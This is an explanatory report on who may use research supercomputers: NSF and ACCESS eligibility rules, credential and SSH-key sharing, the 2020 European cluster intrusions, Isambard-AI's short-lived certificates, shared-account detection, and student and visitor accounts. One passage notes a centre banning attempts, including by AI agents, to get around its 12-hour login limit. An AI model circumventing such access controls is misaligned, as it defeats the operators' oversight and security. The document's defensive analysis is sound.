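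The committee also wrote as though the reforms were already in place. Some were, at least formally, but the new process for international users was still in development and had not launched as of July. The system depended on PIs' declarations and staff's manual checks for most of the period in which the committee was praising it.

### A broader ban from NSF

NSF went much further on 8 July, when it announced in a letter to the research community that it would prohibit the use of its money for research in collaboration with organisations on certain restricted-party lists. According to the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, NSF did this because it considers its existing policies insufficient to deal with the risks of such collaborations.

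The policy binds an award's senior and key personnel, normally the lead researchers. They may not collaborate with a listed organisation on an NSF-funded project. They also may not hold a position at one or take research support from one during the award, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. Steptoe warned of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.

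The number of lists rose from the four in NSF's directive to twelve. UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, reminded its researchers that the government had drawn up these lists under different laws and for different purposes. The lists also carry different legal restrictions, but NSF would now attach the same consequence to all of them. A company listed under an investment rule and a university listed for weapons research would be equally off limits to a chemist with an NSF grant.

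According to Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026), the policy would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees. Two years earlier, NSF had begun assessing the security risk of individual proposals so that some work with China could continue. Mervis (2026), in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, recalls that NSF's head of research security said then that the United States could not lead in science while fixated on "achieving zero risk". Banning listed institutions is far easier than judging each project, although the ACCESS review had given NSF some idea of how hard even the lists are to apply.

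The change looked modest for ACCESS at first. According to ACCESS's *2026-07-14* (2026), an NSF official told the council on 14 July that the policy would affect the programme and advised members to let their own institutions interpret it. A week later, the council decided that NSF was further defining what ACCESS was already doing.

The directive of September 2025 governs who may use a machine, regardless of who pays for the research. The July policy governs whom a grant-holder may work with, whether or not the other person uses a machine. If a colleague at a listed university sent Hale input files and Hale's group ran them, the colleague would need no account, so the ACCESS rules about user accounts would not apply. The July policy would still forbid the collaboration, because Hale's project has an NSF grant. It is less clear whether the policy would apply to a group with a private grant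 or no grant. ACCESS accepts both, and NSF would be paying for the machine but not for the research.

The policy also applies to people who were eligible when the work started. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations With Certain Foreign Entities* warned that it would affect work with former students and postdocs who later join a listed institution. If Priya finished her doctorate and took a job at a listed institution, Hale would have to stop working with her on the NSF project, even on the paper from her own thesis. ACCESS would have to remove her account under the older rule if someone reported that she had moved.

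### Autumn 2026

NSF set the ban to start on 1 October 2026, the first day of the US government's 2027 fiscal year. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* describes full implementation as due in that fiscal year, with NSF already building in the restrictions. Universities had to prepare for certificates at the proposal stage, so the ban would first affect applicants for new grants. Its effect on collaborations under existing grants is less clear.

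By then ACCESS's process for international users should also have been running, if it started in July as planned. The first yearly certifications under it would be due in summer 2027. The five-year award that funds ACCESS ends in spring 2027, and its teams were already preparing plans and budgets in July to ask NSF for a sixth year. The centres had planned a September workshop on what they would need to have ready for April 2027, when someone else might be keeping the records.

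## Shared passwords, keys and sessions

ACCESS spent a year finding out who held accounts on its machines, but that work couldn't show whether the holders were the people using the accounts. If Priya lends her login to somebody, her record stays accurate and she still passes every check. Centres forbid sharing logins, but surveys suggest that it is common in many workplaces. Lent credentials are also hard to distinguish from stolen ones on a cluster, and in 2020 intruders used stolen credentials to move between supercomputers across Europe.

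### What can change hands

| What the other person gets | What it allows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Logging in wherever a password is enough | The holder changes it |
| A second factor, such as a code or a tap on "approve" | Completing a login that also needs the password | A code soon expires. A shared phone or inbox works until the holder changes the settings |
| An SSH private key | Logging in as the holder, any number of times | Somebody removes the matching public key from the cluster |
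| An entry in the account's list of permitted keys | Logging in to the holder's account with one's own key | Somebody deletes the entry |
| An open session | Whatever the holder could do | The session closes |

Federated login has made lending a password riskier. Priya's password for the cluster is also her university password, so anyone who has it may be able to read her email. She has more reason to refuse to lend it than if it worked only on the cluster.

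A second factor is meant to tie a login to whoever holds a particular phone, but groups share second factors too. In *‘It’s Problematic but I’m not Concerned’*, Wang, Faklaris and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 staff and students at a large American research university. In one lab, a graduate student's phone showed a request whenever research assistants in another state tried to open the lab's Gmail account, and the student sometimes struggled to tell whose it was. Another group created an email account just for login codes, so that nobody had to approve a request in the middle of teaching. These accounts were with Google and Amazon. Sharing is harder on a cluster that sends its requests to a user's personal phone.

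An SSH private key is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. The cluster holds only the public key. Davenport (2026) points out in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* that the cluster's administrators therefore can't tell whether a passphrase protects the private key, or even which machines it is on.

The list of permitted keys is a file in the user's account. If it includes a colleague's public key, the colleague can log in with their own private key and work under the account holder's name. They don't need to share a secret, and changing the password doesn't remove the colleague's key from the list. Staff can see the key there, unlike a private key copied to someone's laptop.

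### Why researchers share

Getting an account takes time even when nothing goes wrong. On Isambard, according to BriCS's *Setup*, a new award can take five days to become active. A few additions to a project need a human review, which takes up to 72 hours, and a user whose university login doesn't work may wait three working days for a substitute. These waits are short, but if Lindqvist joins the battery project on a Wednesday and the paper is due on Friday, Lindqvist may be tempted to use Priya's login, which already works.

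*Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier studies in which employees in other workplaces shared passwords because official permission to open a document took too long. In hospitals, students and junior doctors used other people's logins because they needed a system for their work but had no account on it.

People also share passwords to give others access to files. When a doctoral student graduates, the scripts behind a half-finished paper may sit in a directory that only the student's account can open, and the easy solution is to ask for the password. One graduate student told Wang and colleagues in an interview that the lab does not change its shared password for an online research service when somebody leaves.

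Some centres have removed this reason by giving the group a proper route to the files. At Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, default permissions let a PI read data that members of the PI's groups create. GW4 Isambard, the service that ran the earlier Isambard machine, went further. Under its *End of life procedures*, a PI could ask to take over an account, and the user had two weeks to object. That covered former members who had stopped answering email. It also put one person in charge of an account in another person's name, though the centre had a record of the change.

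People also share accounts to save money, since many online services charge per user. This matters less on academic clusters, which generally charge projects for computing time regardless of the number of users. Pressure from colleagues is probably a more relevant reason there. Song and colleagues cite research in which employees found it hard to refuse a colleague who asked for a password, because refusing looked like distrust, and Sam would find it even harder to refuse Hale.

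### What the rules forbid

The University of Alaska Fairbanks forbids users to share an account with anyone "under any circumstances", and counts lending a private SSH key as sharing the account. It directs groups that need the same files to use group permissions instead. Case Western Reserve University's *Acceptable Use Policy for High Performance Computing (HPC) Cluster* (2024) makes users responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, and lets staff log users' activity, jobs and data transfers. ACCESS requires users to protect their private keys, tokens and passwords, and to report any suspected misuse immediately.

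Swinburne, an Australian university, has rules for private keys that apply even if users never share them. Keys must have a passphrase, and users may not keep them on the cluster unless they need them there.

Good intentions don't excuse account sharing on Sulis, a cluster at the University of Warwick. According to its rules, staff can't distinguish innocent sharing from access by an unauthorised third party, so they have to treat the two alike. This seems right to me as a matter of security, though it means that a student who helps a lab-mate breaks the same rule as one who lets in a stranger.

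Isambard has the most legally elaborate terms. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* forbid users to let other people use their accounts "except by agreement with us". The account holder is responsible for all activity under the account, including activity they did not authorise. But "you" in this contract means the user's institution, and whoever clicks "accept" promises that they have authority to bind it. A doctoral student is unlikely to have that authority or to know that it is needed. In practice the penalties fall on the user. BriCS deals with minor breaches itself and may inform the PI or the body that awarded the computing time. For serious breaches, users can expect to be suspended during an investigation and may lose access permanently.

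### How common sharing is

| People surveyed | Number | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| US workers | 1,167 | 23% sometimes shared passwords within their work group, and 7% with somebody elsewhere in the company |
| Workers in another large survey | 1,208 | A third knew a colleague's password, and 22% had shared an account with a colleague |
| US adults | 1,507 | 34% shared passwords or accounts with co-workers |
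| Participants in a small study | 36 | About 20% had shared a work email password with a colleague |
| Israeli medical staff | 299 | 73.6% had obtained a colleague's password in the course of their work |
| Staff and students at one US university | 23 | 17 shared some account, and none shared their personal university email |

Song and colleagues first surveyed 98 US workers, accepting only people who already shared an account, so the survey can explain why people share but not how many do. *Account sharing sheds light on social cybersecurity* (Faklaris, 2021) reports that a second survey received 288 responses. People in the study shared an average of 11 accounts with their co-workers.

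The medical figure comes from Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. It is more than twice any figure from the larger surveys. Medical staff resemble a research lab in some ways, with trainees who come and go and work that can't wait. According to HealthLeaders' *Most Medical Staff Have Improperly Used EMR Passwords*, every resident in the sample had used a colleague's password, as had 83% of interns and 77% of students. The researchers recruited this Israeli sample through Facebook, which may have attracted people with something to say about passwords. In a Spanish survey, *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, more than half of the medical students had used a health professional's password.

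The university interviews need the most careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues sought out people likely to share accounts, such as social media staff and graduate students who manage assistants. Some of the 17 who shared accounts did so officially, through the university's password vault, which records who takes out each password. The study's 74% sharing rate is therefore not an estimate for universities in general.

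They also found that nobody reported sharing the email account linked to their own identity. This matters more for clusters than their other finding, because at most universities the same login gives access to a cluster. People apparently treat a lab's Amazon account differently from an account in their own name. The evidence is self-reported, though, and the university's IT staff had seen exceptions. One said that many people had volunteered their university credentials because they liked and trusted the person helping them. Another had found about 20 students whose parents had given the students' logins to a company that helps with financial aid.

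Sharing an account can also expose other accounts that use the same or a similar password. *Understanding How People Share Passwords* reports a US survey of 300 people in which almost a third reused a personal password, or a variant of one, on a shared account.

None of these surveys asked about supercomputers. I guess from them that lab-mates lend each other sessions and keys fairly often and university passwords less often, and that lending to complete outsiders is rare. The gap between 23% and 7% in the first row of the table is consistent with this.

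### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020 intruders broke into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and Britain, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), an alert from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. They logged in with SSH credentials they had stolen from university members. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* quoted the security team of EGI, which coordinates research computing across Europe, describing an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". As of 20 May, EGI had no evidence that the intruders had reached the data centres in its own federation (EGI, 2020).

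The intruders could move between clusters because researchers already did. Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, says that users start on a university cluster and move up to larger machines, and that heavy users hold accounts on as many machines as they can. SSH keys let them copy data between machines without typing a password each time. On each machine, SSH keeps a file listing the other systems the user has connected to, and many users have a second file with the username and key for each system. Davenport calls the pair "the answer to a villain's prayer". An intruder who controlled one cluster could learn from these files which others its users could reach, and could use any private key that had no passphrase.

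The attack reached Germany before Britain, which it probably entered through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. ARCHER's staff were warned only because Cray, the manufacturer, relayed a warning from the German centre at Jülich through its German and British offices. They closed the machine to users on Monday 11 May.

Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users, half of them students. One of its administrators learned of the trouble late that Monday, from a forwarded email with an unhelpful subject line. On Tuesday afternoon the team found that one affected account also had access to Balena, and that evening Davenport stopped outgoing connections from the cluster. By Wednesday afternoon the team believed that intruders had compromised the cluster itself, and they took it offline. Just before midnight another centre sent them a description of two hidden files that its intruder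 had used. One gave its user complete control of the computer, and the other was probably for altering the logs. The university's filters were also marking the team's emails about the incident as spam.

Late on Wednesday, colleagues at Isambard suggested disabling every SSH key. Bath also had to decide how many passwords to reset. Its 25,000 users all used a single login system, and online exams were to start the following Monday. Standard practice was to reset every password, but Davenport chose to reset only those of people who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May, in case the intruders had installed a program there to collect passwords. There was no evidence of such a program, but it was hard to rule out.

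Balena came back on 22 May, but the team didn't know how the intruders had gained full control. Davenport wrote in 2026 that people without access to classified information still don't know. Press reports said the motive was cryptocurrency mining, and some centres did find mining software, but Davenport and others suspect that the mining was cover for something else.

The centres' responses ranged widely:

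- ARCHER cancelled every password and SSH key. According to Security Magazine's *British Supercomputer ARCHER Suffers Cyberattack*, users would then need both a key and a password.
- The Swiss national centre, CSCS, closed its systems to outside connections until it had restored a safe environment, as ZDNet reported in *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*.
- The Flemish centres had found nothing wrong on their clusters, but VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) gave users a week to replace every older SSH key. VSC, which runs them jointly, also blocked all network addresses outside the universities and most Belgian internet providers. Anyone elsewhere had to use a university VPN, register the address through a web login or ask for an exception.

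Cancelling keys removes the stolen ones, but users then upload new ones that last just as long. Requiring a password as well is a more lasting change, because a copied key file is no longer enough. The Flemish rule limits where a thief can connect from, but it would have done little about an intruder already inside a partner university's network, and much of what happened in 2020 involved such intruders.

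### Second factors and faster revocation

Requiring a second factor stops most people who have only stolen a password. The University of Cambridge's *User Dawn Access* requires new users of Dawn, the sister machine to Isambard-AI, to set up an authentication app and enter a code from it each time they use the portal. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) reports that 35% of internet-facing SSH servers require anything beyond a password. That figure covers servers of every kind, and research clusters may well do better. The paper proposes replacing SSH passwords with passkeys, credentials that a phone or computer manages for its owner. In its trial, many more people managed to set up a passkey than an ordinary SSH key pair.

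Revocation is the harder problem, because a key works until somebody remembers to remove it. Two European systems deal with this by keeping one authoritative record of users:

- *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system that stores SSH keys and group memberships in one place. When an institution's users disappear from that record, they disappear from the rest of the platform.
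- *A lightweight analysis farm for fundamental physics experiments* (2025) describes a cluster where users present a temporary token at each SSH login instead of a key. The cluster checks the token with the central identity service and updates the user's groups. Anyone whom that service has removed can't get in.

Both depend on somebody updating the central record, but there is only one record to update.

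### Isambard-AI, from invitation to cut-off

Isambard-AI in Bristol combines these ideas, and its designers have documented it unusually well. Priya would go through the following steps if her university were on the approved list.

1. A member of staff creates a project in the Isambard portal, with an end date and a limit on computing time, and makes Hale its lead. In *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides, the Isambard team calls this portal the "central source of user truth".
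2. Hale invites Priya by email address. The portal approves most additions automatically. Hale can copy the invitation link and send it some other way, according to an older BriCS guide, but Priya can't redirect the invitation to another address. BriCS tells users in that position to ask the lead for a new one.
3. Priya logs in through her university, using MyAccessID. The portal looks for her email address among the people who may join. If the address isn't there, her registration fails, even though her university has just vouched for her. Alam and colleagues describe this as authentication led by authorisation.
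4. She accepts the terms, and the portal records the date and time. She then picks a short username, which she can never change. She gets a separate Linux account for each project, so her work on two projects never runs under the same name.
5. On her laptop she runs a small program called Clifton, which opens a browser page where she logs in again. The portal confirms that she belongs to an active project and supplies a list of her accounts.
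6. A service called Conch signs her public key together with that information and an expiry time. *Conch*, its documentation, says that it is for cases where "a real human" is getting access. The result is an SSH certificate, which lasts 12 hours according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*.
7. She connects to a jump host, a stripped-down computer that only passes SSH connections on to the supercomputer. The supercomputer's login node admits her because the certificate is in date and has the right signature.
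8. The next day she runs Clifton again.

With certificates, nobody has to install Priya's key on the supercomputer or remember to remove it. StackHPC, a company that worked on the project, gives this as a reason for using them. The alternative is a separate system for installing, replacing and revoking keys.

Priya loses access if Hale removes her from the project or the project reaches its end date. If her university closes her account, she can't log in to get the next certificate. In an emergency, people outside the Isambard team can cut off a single user or shut down the whole jump host without waiting for the team.

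The first three take effect at the next login, so a certificate that Priya obtained that morning should stay valid until the evening unless somebody also blocks her connection. That is much better than a key that nobody has looked at for a year. The university's part may be slower, because some universities let graduates keep their student status for months. A user on one of BriCS's substitute accounts has no university login to revoke.

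A session can stay open after its certificate expires. BriCS therefore forbids users to leave sessions running on the login nodes after they disconnect, closes any session that receives no input for 24 hours, and may end others without warning. It treats any attempt to get around the 12-hour limit, "including by AI agents", as a breach of the access terms.

The design would have helped in 2020, when about 40 hours passed between the first email to reach Bath's team and the moment they took Balena offline. A certificate that an intruder copied at the start would have expired within 12 hours, and the private key alone would have been useless. The intruder could still have used the certificate before it expired, and the jump host's logs would have been the best chance of noticing the intrusion.

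### The user who logs in for someone else

These checks confirm that Priya is present and entitled to use the machine. If she logs in and then lets somebody else use the session, every check passes as it should. Alam and colleagues list several shortcomings of their design, including confusing network zones and the limited reach of academic federations, but they don't mention users who willingly share their sessions.

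Certificates make sharing more work. If Priya shared an ordinary key once in 2024, the borrower might still be logging in with it two years later, after both of them had forgotten the favour. On Isambard, the borrower would need her to log in again every 12 hours. That would stop most casual sharing, and probably all of the forgotten kind. It would not much inconvenience someone with a reason to cooperate every day, such as money or a supervisor's instructions.

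A stricter login doesn't solve this, because Priya could provide a hardware key or a face scan if the centre asked for one. To notice the other person, the centre has to look at what happens after the login.

### Detecting a shared account

Centres already collect much of what they would need. Case Western logs user activity, Alaska's staff routinely examine accounts, and Swinburne's may monitor the contents of files such as job scripts. The usual signs of sharing are these:

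- Overlapping sessions: one account is active from two places at once.
- Improbable travel: an account logs in from Ohio and then, two hours later, from Shanghai.
- Many accounts at one address. This was how the American university found the students whose parents had shared their logins, because all the logins came from one company's address.
- A change in typing rhythm or in the commands that somebody uses.

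Location-based signs of sharing have many innocent explanations. Priya might have a notebook open at her desk and a terminal open on a train. A whole lab may reach the cluster through one network address. A VPN can make somebody in Shanghai appear to be in Ohio, so a centre that requires everybody to connect through one, as Caltech does for users off campus, loses much of the benefit of the travel check unless it also reads the VPN's logs.

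Researchers have measured error rates for typing and command patterns, though not on supercomputers. In 2009, Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion of Carnegie Mellon University compared 14 ways of recognising a typist, using data from 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times. When set to make both kinds of mistake equally often, the best method rejected the right person 9.6% of the time and accepted a wrong one at the same rate. Recognising typists would be harder on a cluster with federated login, because users type their passwords on the university's page and the cluster would have to judge ordinary typing.

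For commands, Matthias Schonlau and colleagues published the classic test in 2001. They inserted blocks of 100 commands from other people into the command histories of 50 Unix users. Their method with the fewest false alarms caught 39% of the inserted blocks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the genuine ones. A year later, Maxion and Tahlia Townsend caught about 62% on the same data, with 1.3% false alarms. Both teams trained their methods on records of only the account's owner typing, so if two people had shared an account from its first week, the methods would have treated them as one user.

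Even false alarm rates that look this low can produce many false alarms when there are many innocent users. Suppose a centre has 10,000 accounts, 1% of which are shared, and its detector catches 90% of the shared accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is better than most of the results above. It would flag 90 shared accounts and 495 that are not shared.

- Shared accounts: 100 × 90% = 90 correct alerts.
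- Other accounts: 9,900 × 5% = 495 false alerts.
- Correct alerts as a share of all alerts: 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%.

More than five in six of the people the centre contacts have done nothing wrong. At half an hour per alert, one person would need more than seven weeks to check them all. The proportion of correct alerts depends heavily on how common sharing is. If people shared 10% of accounts, two-thirds of the alerts would be correct, with 900 correct and 450 false.

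The alerts would be even less useful for eligibility screening, because most people who share an account probably share it with a lab-mate whom the centre would have approved anyway. If one shared account in ten involved somebody the centre would have refused, only 9 of the 585 alerts, or about 1.5%, would concern such a person.

Repeated testing adds to the false alarms. The 1.3% rate applies to each block of 100 commands. If the errors were independent and every user typed ten blocks, each innocent user would have a 12% chance of a false alarm, and the centre would flag roughly 1,200 of them. A centre that checked every login for improbable travel would have the same problem with frequent travellers.

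A second check on the accounts that the first one flags greatly reduces false alerts, provided the two checks make errors for different reasons. With the same error rates, a second check would leave 81 correct alerts and about 25 false ones, so roughly three-quarters would be correct. Overlapping sessions and improbable travel are a poor pair because one VPN can trigger both. Improbable travel and a change in the commands used would be a better pair.

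Some checks raise few false alarms. For example, a centre that still uses permitted-key lists can search them for a public key that appears in two people's accounts, which has few innocent explanations. This search misses anyone who lent a session or a private key. For everything else, staff eventually have to ask the user whether the login was theirs. Someone whose key has been stolen will say no, and the centre can act at once, but someone who is sharing on purpose will probably say yes.

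## Student, class and visitor accounts used for other people

A student who runs simulations for a cousin's company shows none of the signs of account sharing, because the university issued the account properly and the student does all the typing and logs in from the usual places. The same is true of a visiting scholar who runs jobs for an employer back home. Both have a brief or weak tie to the institution, so few people there know what they are working on, and their accounts may stay open after the reason for them has ended.

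### When a student runs somebody else's job

Students often run jobs for other people, because that is much of a research assistant's work. One ACCESS council member said at a September 2025 meeting that the programme's primary users were students and would probably remain so (meeting notes, ACCESS, 2025). A ban on running jobs for others would therefore stop a good deal of ordinary research.

The line depends mostly on whether the calculation belongs to the approved project and whether the PI knows about it. ACCESS requires every user to keep to the project's stated goals, and its allocation policies expect the PI to be aware of what collaborators are doing. Sam might get any of these requests:

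| Who asks Sam | The work | Part of the project? | Does Hale know? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | A battery model for the project | Yes | Yes | Ordinary use |
| Lindqvist, already on the project | An extra run for the joint paper | Yes | Not yet | Allowed, though Sam should mention it |
| Hale | Simulations for a company that pays Hale as a consultant | No | Yes | Misuse, on the PI's instructions |
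| A summer employer | Tests of a product | No | No | Misuse |

The consulting job puts Sam in the worst position. ACCESS forbids using its machines for financial gain and doesn't support confidential commercial work, and Sam personally accepted those terms. But users also agree to follow their PI's instructions, and the PI can end their access. The policy doesn't cover what a student should do when following those instructions would break the terms, and an undergraduate who wants a reference from Hale will probably run the job.

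Supervision works better against the summer employer, at least in a small group. Penn State's *ICDS-ACI Guideline* (2020) let a PI sponsor any number of accounts, for research only, and made the PI responsible for all of them. A PI with five students can ask each of them what they ran last week, but one with sixty accounts has the same responsibility and will mostly see totals. ACCESS also lets a PI delegate adding users to a co-PI or an "allocation manager", so Hale may never have met the newest person on the project.

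Graduate students can lead the smaller projects, but according to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, they must upload a signed letter from their adviser on university letterhead. In the suggested wording, the adviser confirms that they know of the student's interest and intend to guide the work. Holders of an NSF graduate fellowship may send their letter from NSF instead. The smallest kind of request needs only an abstract, so if a company had suggested the project to the student, the adviser would be the person most likely to notice.

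Neither ACCESS's meeting notes nor the centres' policies describe a student caught running an outsider's job, so they can't show how often it happens. In the nearest public case, which involved private gain, NSF's inspector general reported in 2014 that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-funded supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. A student who used fifty hours of computing time to run a friend's job would be much harder to detect.

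### Accounts created in batches

ACCESS's *For Educators* says every student must have their own ACCESS ID, and directs instructors with dozens of students to ACCESS's bulk enrolment service. The instructor submits a list of people, and an ACCESS administrator creates the accounts and returns the usernames for the instructor to add to the class project. ACCESS advises allowing at least another week for the accounts to appear on the machine.

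Some centres have automated more of student enrolment. At TACC, the instructor pastes in a list of email addresses, and each student who follows the emailed instructions joins the project automatically (*Manage Student Access*). Arizona State asks for a roster of names and university usernames (*Academic Course Support for Faculty*).

The students in these batches don't fill in a form as Priya did. On 30 September 2025, the ACCESS team that keeps usage statistics told the council that the number of new users without profile data seemed to be falling, but that new users on training and education allocations still had incomplete profiles. The team presumed that these accounts came from the bulk process. The notes ACCESS published don't include the number of incomplete profiles.

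A blank profile is weak evidence of misuse, because it most likely belongs to a second-year student whose instructor typed a name into a spreadsheet. It is a problem for eligibility screening, though, because the record contains no employer or university to compare with a list. NSF ordered the centres to start screening against its four lists that same day. Three weeks later the council agreed that the new registration system would also cover bulk enrolment, according to ACCESS's *2025-10-21* (2025).

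The reliability of a list of names depends on its source. A university roster comes from the registrar, who has admitted the students and charged them fees, so an instructor can reasonably attest that the students in a class of 200 exist without having spoken to most of them. ACCESS also treats workshops and hackathons as teaching, and an open weekend workshop may have only a sign-up sheet.

Jetstream2, a research cloud allocated through ACCESS, describes two ways to let students use its machines in *Adding Instructors and Students*. Instructors can add students to the project as ordinary users, who can then start, change and delete virtual machines, including one another's. Or instructors can set up the machines themselves and hand out logins, in which case the students need no ACCESS accounts. Jetstream2 suggests the second method for workshops "with an unknown attendee list".

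That is a sensible way to teach forty strangers for an afternoon, but it lets forty people use an NSF-funded system without appearing in any of the records that ACCESS spent the next year cleaning up. ACCESS's rule about individual IDs presumably covers only students whom the instructor adds to the project. The risk is small because the instructor controls what the others can do and the machines are usually deleted afterwards, but ACCESS would not know if an attendee came from a listed institution.

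### Why teaching gets a lighter review

Reviewers of computing requests mainly want to know whether the applicant will waste machine time. Courses give them little to review, since a course has no research plan and usually needs little computing. For most classes, ACCESS asks for one page covering the dates, the number of students and the likely amount of data. The University of Wyoming refuses a class request only if the use is unsuitable or would take up too much of the machine, according to ARCC's *Account Policy*. A grant that gets a light review can still be large. DesignSafe, a site for engineers who study natural hazards, gives educational requests "fast track review" for up to 10,000 node-hours, according to its *HPC Allocations*, which is enough to keep 100 nodes busy for about four days.

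Usage figures for a class are hard to interpret. Jetstream2's *Allocation Considerations* advises instructors to greatly overestimate the hours students will need, because students leave machines running and policing them takes too much time. An instructor who budgets for a machine that runs all week allows 168 hours per student, even if the student works for only six. The total would look normal whether the machine sat idle for the other 162 hours or ran somebody else's calculation, though the processor load would differ.

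The stakes are still low, because a company or foreign laboratory would get more from a cheap cloud subscription than from a student's small virtual machine for one semester. Sharing class accounts matters more because it creates bad records than because it gives outsiders computing power.

### Visitors and leavers

Visitors are a more serious gap because they often join research projects and their records look complete. ACCESS's definition of an international user probably leaves out visiting researchers with a University of Illinois address. The council recognised this risk in March 2026. According to ACCESS, one member said many international people had Illinois addresses that "last a long time".

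If Chen, the doctoral student from a listed Chinese university, had spent the year in Illinois instead of Britain, Chen would have an American institution and email address. Hale could add Chen in a minute, without the justification and staff review that Lindqvist needs. The ban on people associated with the Entity List would still apply, but enforcing it would depend on Hale knowing about Chen's other university and checking it. After Chen went home a year later, the Illinois mailbox would still receive the codes and reminders that ACCESS sends.

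ACCESS requires users' main address to be from their current organisation. Its staff can't easily tell whether an address is out of date, because old and current addresses look identical. The council's solution was to identify people who had changed institutions when projects came up for renewal.

How long the address lasts depends on the university:

- At Macalester, a college in Minnesota, students who take a course without seeking a degree lose their accounts on 15 February after the autumn term or 15 July after the spring term, unless they register again. Macalester's *Deletion of Non-Degree Seeking Student Network and Email Accounts Policy* (2017) covers high-school students and exchange students, among others.
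- Washington University in St. Louis can give a university email address to some visitors and retired professors who are neither staff nor students, under Washington University's *Academic Services Access Guidelines*.
- In an email discussion among university IT staff, Bolton (2020) wrote that visiting professors' accounts mostly go as soon as the affiliation ends.

ACCESS bars retired scholars from its machines, but one with a Washington University address would pass the check that matches addresses to institutions.

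*Aalto user IDs and emails for visitors*, from Aalto University in Finland, describes usernames and email addresses that begin with "ext-". A computing centre that knew the convention could identify a visitor from the address. But mail to the visitor's old, unmarked address can still arrive, so a centre that checks an address by sending a code to it could accept the old one. The staff of a cluster with users from several hundred universities would also have to learn each one's convention. The affiliation label in a federated login is a better way to identify visitors where the university sends it.

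Long-lived email addresses are useful because researchers print them on papers and readers write to them for years. They become a problem when a centre treats a mailbox as proof of employment.

### Bought logins and cheating in online courses

People have paid to use other people's university accounts. In the clearest case, a 2018 US indictment, prosecutors alleged that the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, had broken into about 8,000 professors' accounts in the United States and 21 other countries, and that a related website let customers in Iran log in to university libraries with the stolen accounts. *Understanding Cyber Threats Against the Universities, Colleges, and Schools* (2023) describes a similar technique, in which an email imitating the university library leads to a false login page, which then sends the victim on to the real library. In May 2022 the FBI warned that Russian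 criminal forums were offering credentials for many American universities, at prices from a few dollars to several thousand.

These accounts were stolen, and most of their owners did not know. It is harder to show that students or visitors sell their own accounts. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) argues that somebody could acquire university email accounts in bulk and use them to flood a conference with machine-written papers. It withholds the methods on ethical grounds, and its evidence is indirect, with no count of accounts sold. It cites fake reviewer profiles built on university email aliases, the underground business in automated account registration, and security flaws in universities' student record systems.

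The library cases apply only partly to clusters. Nearly everybody at a university may use its library, so any account is worth buying, but a cluster admits only people who have an account there, and few students or staff do. On ACCESS, someone who bought a random professor's login would need a project to get computing time. Either a PI would have to add them to one, or they would have to apply to lead one in the professor's name. The smallest projects get the least scrutiny, though the centre that owns the machine must still agree to provide the hours. A bought university address could also make a newcomer look domestic, which is the same weakness as in the visitor's case.

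The best measurements of account misuse by students come from online courses, not clusters. *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (2015) examined 115 courses from Harvard and MIT, with 1.9 million enrolments, for people who collected answers with one account and submitted them with another. It attributed 1,237 certificates to this practice, about 1.3% of those awarded in the 69 courses where it occurred. The 1.3% shouldn't be used as an estimate for clusters, because it covers one person using several accounts, not several people sharing one. Duplicate accounts are also easier to create in online courses, where anybody can quickly open one for free, than on ACCESS, which allows one ID per person and merges or cancels duplicates.

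The study ignored any pair of accounts in a group of ten or more that usually connected from the same network address, because they might be classmates on one router. A cluster that used this exclusion would have missed the students whose logins all came from one financial aid company's address, but a cluster without it would flag classes that meet in a room with Wi-Fi.

### What the controls cost honest students

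An end date is the simplest control. ACCESS ties a class project to the length of the course and normally refuses extensions, so that it and the centres can close unused accounts. Staff at HCC, the University of Nebraska's computing centre, lock class accounts one week after the semester and remove the files, after sending up to three warning emails. The University of Georgia deletes accounts and data at the semester's end, according to GACRC's *Class Account Creation*. Students who have an extension because of illness, or who have not yet copied their files, can lose access or data. Nebraska exempts students who also belong to a research group.

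Under NJIT's *HPC Policies*, course access ends with the semester unless a PI sponsors the student. In Canada, the University of Manitoba's *Access and Usage Conditions* require a faculty sponsor for students, postdocs and outside collaborators who want a national computing account. Requiring a sponsor ensures that somebody has a reason to know each user, but it also favours students who already know a professor. A student who falls out with an adviser may also lose access to the machine.

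Renewal identifies people who have left only if somebody checks carefully. Wyoming relies on the sponsor to remove the class group at the end of term, and sponsors forget. The *Project and Account Policies* of NREL, now called NLR, end a user's agreement after a year, or sooner if the laboratory's contract with the user's employer ends. The second condition suits visitors better because it depends on the contract rather than anybody's memory, but it doesn't cover a person who leaves an employer whose contract continues.

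Current affiliation data can be used to remove access automatically. *Add a Class* describes a system at Southern Methodist University that updates class access every hour from the enrolment records, starting a week before the semester. A student who drops the course should lose access within the hour. A student whose enrolment lapsed over an unpaid fee would presumably lose it just as quickly, even with an assignment due that night.

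Small quotas limit the damage from misuse, whoever is using the account. Virginia Tech makes its teaching allocations smaller and shorter than its research ones. These limits are a modest inconvenience to honest users, but a larger one to a student whose class project becomes promising late in the term.

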